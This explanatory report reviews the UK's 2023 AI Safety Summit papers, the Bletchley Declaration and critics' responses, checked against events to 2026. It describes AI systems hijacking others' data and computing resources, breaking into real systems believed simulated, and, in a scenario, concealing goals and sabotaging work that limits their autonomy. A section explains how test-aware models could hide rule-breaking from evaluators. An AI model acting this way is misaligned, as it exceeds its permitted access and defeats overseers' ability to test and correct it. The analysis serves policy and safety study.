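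| Uncertainty | Unpredictable advanced AI | AI disrupts the workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a knife edge | AI disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The vote selected for variety and interest, so the five scenarios are not the five most likely. In the workshops, the same experts thought it most coherent to pair high capability with access controlled by large companies, and low capability with open access, because slow progress lets small developers catch up. Two of the scenarios depart from these pairings. "Unpredictable advanced AI" has the highest scores for both capability and access, and "AI disappoints" has the lowest for both. Surprising combinations are useful for testing a plan, but they make the set a poor guide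 to what will happen.

GO-Science deliberately left new British government action out of the five scenarios, so that officials could add a policy and see what it would change. It also left out any "largely benign or favourable" scenario, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action. All five scenarios therefore involve harms, regardless of how likely those harms are. GO-Science warned against reading them as inevitable, and described a good future separately in Annex C.

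This may have affected the public research that accompanied the scenarios. GO-Science had a company called Thinks discuss them with members of the public, who put safety above capability and found the risks easier to picture than the opportunities. The second result is not very surprising, since participants were responding to five troubled futures. GO-Science said the exercise was smaller and quicker than it would have liked.

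### The five worlds and late 2026

Annex C lists a few turning points in 2025 for most of the scenarios, which makes those scenarios easier to check than stories about 2030 usually are.

#### Unpredictable advanced AI

In one of the paper's scenarios, open-source developers combine many smaller systems into highly autonomous agents in the late 2020s and release them to everyone. Scientists use them to make rapid discoveries, but other users cause accidents or launch attacks. By 2030 the intelligence services learn that terrorists are trying to use the agents to make biological weapons.

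In Annex C, the story starts with a conflict that disrupts the supply of advanced chips in 2025, so open-source researchers have to learn to get more from fewer chips. No such conflict happened, although DeepSeek showed that a developer could train a strong open model cheaply. Capable agents arrived years earlier than in the story, and they came from large companies with closed models.

The scenario's agents put their main objective ahead of avoiding "collateral damage" and hijack other people's data and computing resources to finish a task. GO-Science wrote this when AutoGPT was still getting stuck in loops. The description fits the incidents of summer 2026 closely, and better than anything in the main paper's passages on loss of control, which concentrated on systems that seek influence.

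#### AI disrupts the workforce

In one of the paper's scenarios, large technology companies sell narrow but very capable systems that automate work in IT, accounting and transport. The systems do what their operators expect, but unemployment and poverty rise. The public turns against AI for economic reasons and worries much less about its safety.

According to Annex C, a shortage of data centres in 2025 pushes developers towards narrow systems that need less computing power, and lasting inflation makes workers expensive by comparison. Developers actually kept building general models. They also built data centres that the Government Office for Science expected to be among the largest infrastructure projects in history. In 2026 only about a quarter of British firms used AI, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees used it. Hiring had slowed more for entry-level jobs and jobs most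 exposed to AI, but there was little firm evidence that AI was the cause.

GO-Science later found that the scenario had understated the use of AI. In 2026 it raised the score for this from 3 to 5 out of 5, because job losses on that scale would require far more firms to adopt the technology.

#### AI "Wild West"

Many suppliers, some of them in authoritarian states, sell moderately capable systems. Criminals clone voices and faces, spies steal trade secrets, and the police can't keep up with the number of cases. New digital businesses make up for some of the jobs lost to automation.

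The turning points for 2025 include dark web tools for phishing and identity theft, and cheap, capable AI products that authoritarian states market worldwide. The forecast about cheap products was nearly right. By 2026 GO-Science regarded China as the leader in open models, and the NCSC partly attributed that autumn's rise in attacks to such models. But the best systems are far more than moderately capable, and a few American companies still dominate the frontier.

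#### Advanced AI on a knife edge

In one of the paper's scenarios, a large company launches a system that it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. Businesses, patients and workers benefit. The system has passed all the agreed checks, but evaluators can't test every possible use and suspect it might be able to bypass its safeguards.

Annex C adds that this system can work on one task for days or weeks. Actual progress towards that has been quick. The Government Office for Science cited METR's estimate that the length of software tasks that leading models complete successfully about half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It cautioned that the measure covers only one kind of work. On capability, this scenario has been the most accurate of the five so far, with four years of its timetable left.

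The scenario was too optimistic about safety, which GO-Science had scored at 4 out of 5. It describes doubts about a system that has behaved well, but in the incidents of 2026, agents misbehaved during the tests themselves. GO-Science had already cut the score to 1 in the version it published in June 2026, before most of these incidents.

#### AI disappoints

In one of the paper's scenarios, AI progress slows, models keep making mistakes, and people have to supervise them closely. Investors move their money to fusion energy and quantum computing. By 2030, only organisations that have overcome practical obstacles use AI agents, and most people are indifferent to AI.

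Of the paper's scenarios, this one has matched events least. External funding for AI companies grew by 40% in 2024 and by more than 200% in 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. Progress could still slow before 2030, but AI would by then be more capable than it ever becomes in the scenario.

### How GO-Science revised the set

Official expectations of AI had risen by the time GO-Science prepared its 2026 scenarios with AISI and DSIT. The 2023 scenario "AI disappoints" became "Slow Burn", in which progress slows after 2028 but AI still writes nearly all software and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. The lowest capability score, which in 2023 meant gradual improvement in chatbots that wait for instructions, now means systems considerably better than those of 2026.

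Annex C lists "wildcards", events that the Government Office for Science considered possible but not likely by 2030. They included an AI system that improves itself until it exceeds all humans at all tasks, and a movement to protect AI systems themselves. In 2026, something close to the first became the main plot of a scenario called "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 and a campaign for AI rights is part of the background.

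"Take-Off" combines "Unpredictable advanced AI" with "Advanced AI on a knife edge". Its leading system acquired goals during training that it conceals, and it quietly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy, whereas the earlier story left open whether the system was misaligned. GO-Science also added "Augmented Growth", in which most workers keep their jobs and countries agree on safety standards, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. This looks like an admission that the first set's gloom was a drawback. GO-Science also made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI.

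### Systems that recognise a test

In the "knife edge" scenario, evaluators get good results from the new system but don't know whether it is safe or is behaving well because it has recognised the test. The Government Office for Science asked how far anyone could trust test results from a system that knew it was being tested. In Annex A, it listed the ability to tell testing from deployment among possible future capabilities and cited early research on this ability.

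Tests can understate the danger of a model that recognises when it is being tested. For example, a model might break its rules in 10% of real tasks, but recognise 90% of tests and behave perfectly in those. If it breaks the rules in 10% of the remaining tests, evaluators will see violations in only 1% of all tests, a tenth of the real rate. Running more tests of the same kind will only make them more confident in the wrong figure.

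GO-Science set this scenario near 2030, but by 2026 evaluators were already dealing with models that recognise tests. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to vary whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same, or look for signs of deliberate underperformance inside the model, as AISI did with its probes.

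The incidents of 2026 also exposed a danger missing from GO-Science's scenario, in which a system behaves well because it takes its situation for a test. In Anthropic's four cases, Claude models broke into real systems that their testers had told them were simulated. A model that mistakes the real world for a test may do things it would otherwise refuse to do. Making tests more realistic to catch the problem GO-Science described also makes models more likely to confuse tests with the real world.

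Better situational awareness could help as well as harm. In two of its 2026 scenarios, including "Augmented Growth", the Government Office for Science describes "greater situational awareness" making AI systems harder to manipulate or hijack, since a system that understands its circumstances is more likely to notice when someone is deceiving it. In Annex A, GO-Science lists the same ability among its five warning signs without mentioning this benefit. The skill that helps an agent avoid being fooled by a criminal is much the same as the one that lets it recognise when it is being tested.

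## The Bletchley Declaration and the summit discussions

The Bletchley Declaration needed wording that the European Union and 27 other governments, including those of the United States and China, would accept, whereas British officials could write the October papers without anyone else's agreement. The UK government published the result as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a short text without annexes or technical detail.

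### What the countries wrote about risk

The Declaration opens with two paragraphs mostly about benefits. The third paragraph covers the risks of AI in general, and the fourth covers those of frontier AI.

For AI in general, the countries listed issues that need attention, including human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias and privacy. They also noted "unforeseen risks" from AI that manipulates content or generates deceptive content, although "unforeseen" is an odd description because Annex B had just predicted more deepfakes. They called all of these issues "critically important" and urgent.

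The countries wrote that frontier AI poses "particular safety risks" from intentional misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They said this was partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier AI amplifying risks such as disinformation.

These two sources are the categories the UK government had chosen in September for the summit. The discussion paper's third heading, societal harms, is not a separate category in the passage on frontier AI. The table shows where the paper's contents ended up.

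| Discussion paper | Declaration |
|---|---|
| **Societal harms:** degraded information environment | Deceptive content, under AI in general |
| **Societal harms:** job disruption | Absent |
| **Societal harms:** bias | Under AI in general |
| **Misuse:** dual-use science | "Biotechnology", with no mention of chemistry |
| **Misuse:** cyber-attacks | "Cybersecurity" |
| **Misuse:** disinformation | A risk that frontier AI may amplify |
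| **Loss of control:** people hand over decisions | At most "appropriate human oversight", under AI in general |
| **Loss of control:** systems act against human control | "Issues of control" |
| **Cross-cutting risk factors** | Poor understanding of capabilities, and a call for better testing, but nothing on races, market concentration or open release |

Near the end of the declaration, the countries set an agenda "for addressing frontier AI risk". For bias, privacy and the other general risks, they welcomed the work of existing international bodies, although the declaration used stronger adjectives for these risks than for the frontier ones.

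The word "unintended" also changes the boundary between misuse and loss of control. The discussion paper treats a terrorist giving an AI system the goal of preserving itself as an example of loss of control. Under the Declaration that would be misuse, which is tidier. But the new wording leaves out gradual loss of control. A company could hand its decisions to systems that follow human intent and still find, ten years later, that nobody on the staff knows how to take the decisions back.

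The countries also widened the definition of frontier AI. The UK government had left powerful narrow systems out of its discussion paper, but the Declaration includes "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm, so a model that only designs proteins could be in scope.

### How the wording softened

Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, quoted from a draft dated 16 October that had gone to summit attendees. Officials hoped to settle the final wording by 25 October, the day the discussion paper came out. Comparing the quoted passages with the final text shows what changed in the last two weeks.

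| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from "the most dangerous capabilities" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from "the most significant capabilities" |
| Misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks may arise" |
| Control | Systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
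| Models whose developers have special duties | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |
| How people develop and use AI | "must be" safe and human-centric | "should be" |
| Tests | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

The final text includes "catastrophic", the word Sunak most wanted, and its "serious" is if anything stronger than the draft's "significant". The passage on control lost the most. The draft explained the fear much as the discussion paper described active loss of control, but someone reading only the final text could take "issues of control" to mean a faulty off-switch. The idea that an AI system might seek influence was the most disputed claim in the discussion paper, so it was an obvious thing to cut from a text that needed unanimity. It is unclear who asked for the change.

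The British press office seems to have kept working from the older draft. Its announcement of the agreement, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), refers to "potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities", a phrase from that draft. It also says "the most urgent and dangerous risks" lie in frontier AI, although the countries had not ranked the risks that way. It reports that the countries "noted" risks such as bias and privacy, which they had called critically important.

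### What the countries undertook to do

Under the declaration's agenda, the countries would identify risks of shared concern and build a scientific understanding of them, and each would develop its own policies in proportion to the risks. As part of the policy work, they mentioned more transparency from developers, ways to measure and test models, and more expertise inside governments. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and they looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

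The Bletchley Declaration is not legally binding. It sets no threshold of capability or computing power at which a government must act and no deadline except the next meeting, and it creates no body to check who has done what. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times. On frontier risks, for example, the countries resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". Under the declaration, developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their most powerful systems, but the countries only encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities.

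The countries also left each government free to classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so none had to change its domestic plans to sign. They could hardly have agreed otherwise, because those plans differed. The EU was about to finish a law on AI, President Biden had signed an executive order two days before the summit, and Britain planned no AI bill in the coming session of Parliament, according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). Milligan and Deutsch reported that the European Commission had wanted any agreed approach to fit its own legislation.

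### The signatories and the negotiation

The 28 countries, by region, were:

- **Europe:** France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- **The Americas:** Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States
- **The Middle East:** Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates
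- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda

The European Union joined in its own right, and New Zealand followed on 23 October 2024.

Nine of the countries did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. They were China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. The government had left discussion of AI's wider risks to such bodies, so the summit offered these nine an international forum on AI that the others already had elsewhere.

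The non-government guests were less varied than the governments. Hall and Ray (2023) wrote in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* that these guests learned of their invitations a month or less before the summit, when a British visa took three weeks on average. Hall and Ray thought this timing had helped to fill the list with American and European institutions. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, had just joined the United Nations' advisory body on AI.

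#### China

Matt Clifford described the negotiation after the summit in *Matt Clifford*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview. The organisers wanted a global agreement, which they expected from the start to be "thin", and closer cooperation among Western countries. Inviting China was unpopular with parts of the governing party, and Sunak's predecessor Liz Truss criticised it publicly. Clifford thought a discussion of AI governance without China would not have been credible.

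Clifford travelled to Beijing with some of the summit team and found officials and companies more willing to talk than he had expected. At the Beijing Academy of AI, researchers presented a list of dangers that included autonomous replication and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He found the list "extremely similar" to what he would have read on a Western AI safety forum. This similarity may explain why misuse and control survived the talks, although a research institute's slides are only indirect evidence of what the Chinese government believed.

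The summit came soon after the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China on 17 October, the day after the date on the draft. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, defended the open release of models and told the opening session that every nation had the right to develop and use AI. Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, quoted an analyst, Bill Drexel, who took the second point as a reference to the chip controls. Drexel doubted that the two powers would cooperate much, but Robert Trager of Oxford pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons while on bad terms. Their example shows that rivals can agree on a danger, but unlike the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Declaration imposed no obligations on its signatories.

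Clifford's interviewer, Jordan Schneider, objected that it is easy to agree that a new technology is important, and that the difficulty starts when somebody proposes limits. Clifford accepted this as fair, but said China had been willing to talk that autumn because it felt far behind in AI, with the chip controls apparently working. Within months, he said, Chinese developers had regained confidence, and he was unsure whether even the Declaration would have been possible by the following May. He considered the Declaration small but worth having because both sides had once accepted its language.

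The US and Chinese governments kept talking after Bletchley. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) lists a round of official talks on AI, UN resolutions that both governments supported, and an agreement to limit the use of AI in the control of nuclear weapons. It is unknown whether these steps resulted from the summit.

### The four roundtables on risk

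On 1 November, while the governments were announcing their agreement, delegates discussed the risks in four groups. Four more groups then discussed what developers, governments, the international community and scientists should do. The UK government went over the points from each group with the chairs and published them that day, one page per group, as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The document names no speakers, so any sentence might record a consensus or one person's remark. It also states that it is not British policy.

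#### Misuse

François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's industry minister, chaired the discussion of misuse. His group concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people to carry out attacks, including designing biological or chemical weapons. This was a firmer conclusion than the one in the government's discussion paper, which said it was unclear whether frontier models added anything in biology to what a web search would provide. No better evidence had emerged in the week between the two. RAND was still running its comparison, which later showed no significant difference.

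#### Unpredictable advances

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the group on sudden leaps in capability. Its members expected AI to keep surprising people as investment grew, partly because developers would connect models to other systems in too many combinations for anyone to test before release. They wanted testing under secure conditions and thought the promise of benefits did not justify rushing it. They also recorded "particular concern" about the open release of models, which developers cannot then withdraw. A Chinese vice-minister defended open release on the same day.

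#### Loss of control

Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, chaired the group on loss of control. According to the opening of its summary, existing systems were fairly easy to control because they needed prompting, usually failed at long plans and could do little in the real world. The group saw no existential risk from them and thought it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control.

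The next sentence of the roundtable summary comes almost word for word from GO-Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. It says there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI that was "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". The annex immediately adds that many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely. The summary omits this and instead calls the question "an active discussion among AI researchers". The copying suggests that officials wrote some of the summary from their own papers, though a participant may have quoted the annex.

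The group then went further than any government did at the summit. It suggested that "greater restrictions upon, or potentially even a pause in" some frontier development might be suitable in the near term. This would let people keep the benefits of existing AI while researchers worked on safety. The argument depends on the group's earlier judgement that existing models were safe enough to keep using. It also depends on compliance, as noted in the summary, since careless developers could get ahead by ignoring a pause that careful ones observed. The group did not propose how long a pause should last, what should trigger it or how to enforce it.

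The group's last point concerned the gradual loss of control, which the Declaration leaves out. The group thought some decisions should never be left to an AI system. CSIS reported that delegates had "resolved to define" a set of such decisions, but the published summary records only the view that such decisions exist, not a resolution to define them.

#### Integration into society

Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center chaired the fourth group, on AI in society. In the most strongly worded sentence of the day, the group's summary described the societal risks of known frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

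The group on loss of control, which had found no existential risk in current models, meant something different by "existential". It meant a threat that could kill everybody or bring down civilisation, while this group meant one that could end democracy even if everybody lived. This group surely chose the word deliberately, since the risks called "existential" got the most attention at the summit. But the summary offers no evidence for so sweeping a claim, and AI might damage some of the things on its list, such as fairness, without ending them.

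The group's proposals were more practical than those on loss of control, because most needed no new science. It said governments could clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI, and use their own purchasing to set standards for evaluating it. Evaluators should consider a model's effects on society and the setting in which people use it, and keep testing it after release. Members of the public, including young people, should sit on government advisory boards.

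#### The second set of discussions

The groups that discussed what to do were mostly more cautious. Donelan's group, on developers, wanted companies to improve their safety policies within "months, not years", but said these were a baseline and could not replace regulation. A group on national policy, chaired by Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, listed misuse, loss of control and wider societal harms together, as the discussion paper had. The scientists' group, chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, was blunt. Its summary states that "current models are not the answer" and calls for new designs that are safe from the start, with off-switches nobody can remove.

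### The Chair's summary and the science report

The UK published its own account of the whole event, *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), on 2 November. According to the summary, the roughly 150 attendees recognised misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as "particularly pressing". Leaps in capability are an addition to the Declaration's two items, although they are less a kind of harm than a reason why harms might arrive without warning.

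The summary gives societal risks less weight. It changes the fourth group's "existential threat" to an "urgent threat", and reports even that only as something people had suggested. It acknowledges that participants disagreed about which risks should come first. It also says they wanted to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, which is hard to reconcile with calling only frontier risks particularly pressing. The drafters were probably recording the views of two camps. Many of the civil society groups most critical of the summit had not been invited.

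The summary also lists eight "more ambitious" subjects for later summits. Some, such as open models, election interference and fair access to the benefits of AI, are topics rather than proposals. The more definite ideas were:

- turning companies' voluntary commitments into law or regulation in due course;
- presuming a model dangerous until somebody proves it safe, either for all current models or above a certain level of capability;
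- letting governments test models early in training as well as before and after release;
- setting limits on how often a system may fail or surprise its users;
- requiring an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure.

Requiring proof of safety would have been by far the most drastic option. Because tests could not reliably show that a model lacked a dangerous ability, a strict version of the rule would have kept every new frontier model off the market. A milder version, which required developers to pass a set of tests at each "gate", was feasible once the tests had been agreed.

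A smaller group made a separate deal on testing that day. The *Safety Testing* (2023) statement lists ten countries, the EU and the leading Western developers. It covers testing new models for national security, safety and societal risks, before and after release. Here too, the Chair's summary is firmer than the statement itself. According to the summary, participants "agreed to state-led testing" before release. In the statement, they recognised the importance of collaborating on tests, and governments would invest in testing capacity "depending on their circumstances". China is not on the list, but Hall and Ray wrote that Wu attended closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, which nobody acknowledged publicly at the time.

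All the countries present, including China, welcomed one concrete project, the "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The British government had proposed it in the papers sent out with the October draft. DSIT commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing group, with a panel of the countries' representatives to advise him. Governments could therefore comment on the science without negotiating it line by line as they had the Declaration. The October plan was for a report every year, but the Chair's summary promised only one, though others followed.

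## What critics and supporters said

Most of the public argument in autumn 2023 was about the summit's agenda, and few critics discussed the papers in detail. The first objections came within hours of the government announcing the agenda, a month before it published the papers. Some critics thought officials were worrying about the wrong dangers or listening to the wrong people. Others shared the government's concerns but wanted laws instead of discussion papers.

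### Whether distant risks crowd out present ones

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The campaign group Connected by Data organised the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO signed it. The signatories thought the event "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier AI. Their examples of harm included workers fired by an algorithm, loan applicants judged by their postcode, and police forces using discredited software to predict crime.

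Few of those examples need a frontier model. A bank can profile applicants with a simple statistical program, and police forces were using predictive software years before ChatGPT. The discussion paper's section on societal harms therefore only partly answers the criticism. It covers bias, jobs and false information as they arise from frontier AI, so it offers little help to someone wrongly refused a loan by an older program.

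The government had left such problems to other work, in Britain mainly its white paper on AI regulation. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle, pointed out in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes". It created no new law, but it gave existing regulators five principles to take into account, and laws on discrimination and data protection still applied. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, and Allan Nixon, a former special adviser to the Prime Minister, also called the summit's focus too narrow.

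US Vice President Kamala Harris made the point more gently on 1 November, at the American embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons were profound threats that demanded global action. She also described a pensioner who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She wanted "AI safety" to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". CSIS thought this was arguably a diplomatic version of what many sceptics were saying.

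Harris was asking for a longer list of risks, while the letter's signatories wanted different priorities. A government can lengthen its list without taking attention or money away from other risks. The signatories' complaint matters only if the attention or money spent on distant risks would otherwise have gone to present ones. GO-Science had partly conceded their point in Annex A, which said that neglecting clear near-term risks was inefficient. The signatories likewise argued that tackling today's harms would lay the foundations for managing later ones. But GO-Science left the details of today's harms to other publications, such as reports by the OECD and the IMF.

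#### Testing the distraction argument

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether alarming news about AI distracts the public from its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated AI's possible effects.

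The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no drop. However, half the participants in the second experiment were British and all those in the third were American, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

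Participants thought existential risks would have roughly the same impact as immediate ones. This is hard to understand if they had extinction in mind, and it suggests caution about the ratings. Five headlines are also a much weaker influence than a year of news coverage.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that these results count against the simplest version of the argument, in which people who hear about one danger care less about another. It leaves open whether institutions behave this way when they set agendas, fund research and choose experts. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, questions a different step, the claim that talk of existential risk drives hype and investment in AI. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT brought in the investment, which then made people more worried.

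*Large language models and generative AI* (2024), by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, traces how British AI policy and institutions changed during 2023. In April the government asked its new taskforce to build up British AI and encourage people to use it. By November the taskforce had become a safety institute with about £400 million to spend by the end of the decade, and DSIT had taken back the taskforce's other work. In between, the government disbanded two advisory bodies with broader interests, the AI Council and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The Centre's Fairness Innovation Challenge had a budget of £400,000, about a thousandth of the institute's.

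These facts fit the distraction argument but do not prove it. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the committee that the government had disbanded the two bodies because it needed to be more agile. The government was also paying for other research on trustworthy AI. Even if nobody had feared a catastrophe, ministers might not have spent £400 million on work on bias.

The committee's main worry, unlike the open letter's, was that "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety" was drawing attention away from commercial opportunity as well as near-term risks. It also thought Britain could not lead on safety for long without a thriving AI industry. Wendy Hall, the Southampton computer scientist, told the committee that the government had pivoted into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, replied that the work was still balanced even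 if the rhetoric had changed.

Both sides may have overlooked the global South. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) argues that neither existential risk nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes what AI might do there. One of its examples is Kenya, which had serious trouble with online misinformation before large language models existed.

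### Objections to the word "frontier"

Infosecurity Magazine traced the term "frontier AI" to an OpenAI white paper from July 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI adopted the term later that month when they founded the Frontier Model Forum. Critics suspected the companies of using it to postpone regulation and exempt their existing products. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term that excludes the existing models from governance".

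That was a fair description of the companies' definition. The forum defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", so no existing model could qualify. In September the British government changed this to "match or exceed", which covered GPT-4 and its rivals and answered half of Strait's objection.

The other half still applies, because older models stop counting as "frontier" while people are still using them. The cheap open models that the NCSC partly blamed for the rise in attacks in 2026 probably don't meet a strict definition of the term.

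The Lords committee avoided the difficulty in its own inquiry by studying large language models, a category that doesn't depend on a model's age. But a definition based on one technology would miss dangerous systems built in other ways, and the government had wanted to allow for such systems.

The term "frontier AI" did not clearly benefit the leading companies. Rules for frontier AI would apply first to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and spare their smaller competitors. The leading companies would gain only if such rules replaced wider ones. In 2023 Britain was planning no binding rules of either kind, so the definition affected what officials focused on but did not exempt anyone from a legal duty.

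### Invitations and influence

Matt Clifford said the organisers could invite only 100 people because the venue was small, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. The venue's size does not explain how they chose the guests. CSIS reported that most of the civil society organisations in London for the summit met separately at the British Library. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress said the future of AI should not be left to "tech bros and politicians". The guest list also drew a diplomatic complaint because the government had invited China but left out 21 of the EU's 27 members.

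Some of the groups inside Bletchley Park agreed with those outside. In a joint statement, which the AI Now Institute published as *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, they wrote that the organisers had invited only a small subset of civil society, and that their own views could not represent everyone else's. They also said companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and Marietje Schaake, who had chaired one of the roundtables. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, also signed, so the two camps overlapped more than the argument over distraction suggests.

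On the summit's second day, Amba Kak, who ran the AI Now Institute, warned ministers and executives that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). In her view, a few companies had accumulated data, computing power and staff through a business built on surveillance, and governments had let it happen.

Critics made two charges of capture. The Open Data Institute told the Lords committee that large companies had shaped the agenda. The other charge was that a school of thought preoccupied with human extinction had shaped it. The committee cited a Politico article headlined "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". The charges can overlap, because the heads of several leading companies had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but they imply different motives. A company that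 wants light regulation has little reason to frighten ministers, unless it expects the resulting rules to hurt its rivals more.

The papers contain evidence for and against industry capture. The main paper's reviewers included three people from AI companies and nobody from a trade union or campaign group. But officials controlled by the companies would hardly have chosen Arvind Narayanan as a reviewer or published GO-Science's warning that the industry has incentives to exaggerate.

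The Lords committee looked closely at Ian Hogarth, who had invested extensively in AI companies before he took over the taskforce. DSIT had said he would sell his personal holdings in businesses that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The committee found no suggestion of a link between his investments, his appointment and the change in policy, and it commended him for accepting a financial loss. It complained about secrecy, because the government had set no deadline for confirming publicly that the sales and other measures were complete. It wanted that confirmation within six months of any similar appointment.

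The committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". It recommended that DSIT bring in outsiders to challenge its policies, and that the AI Safety Institute appoint ethicists and social scientists as advisers. When it asked Camrose what his department was doing about capture, he suggested no stronger governance measures. The companies' influence now comes more from controlling who can test their models than from invitations.

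### Speculation and preprints

GO-Science acknowledged in the UK government's edition of Annex A that many of its references were "necessarily pre-prints", meaning papers posted before peer review. It added that it had not done justice to some important considerations, and that the paper needed more from the behavioural and social sciences.

Relying on preprints was hard to avoid, because peer review often takes a year or more and GPT-4 had been public for seven months. An assessment limited to reviewed work would have described models that the leading companies had already replaced. The lack of social science is harder to excuse, because researchers had studied for decades how people use and trust automated systems.

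Other critics objected to the focus on existential risk. In 2023, a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* (2024), which discusses the editorial, also quotes the *Washington Post* calling existential risk "purely hypothetical" and derived from "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture".

The Lords committee's criticism was more useful because it included a scale for measuring risks. The committee found little consistency in how official and academic publications described AI risks, and its examples included the discussion paper, its first two annexes and the Bletchley Declaration. Without shared terms, it wrote, nobody could easily judge how large the problems were or which should take priority. It took its scale from Britain's National Risk Register, which defines a catastrophic event as one that kills more than 1,000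 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. It asked the government to publish a classification and register of AI risks, preferably in line with how the government assesses other threats to national security.

On that scale, the committee thought a catastrophe caused by language models was unlikely within three years, although it could not rule one out. It expected minor to moderate security risks in that period, which in the register means up to 200 deaths. It called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and said they must not distract policymakers. Michael Wooldridge, the committee's specialist adviser, had also advised GO-Science, which had found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat. The two conclusions are compatible, since people can exaggerate a risk even if it can't be ruled out.

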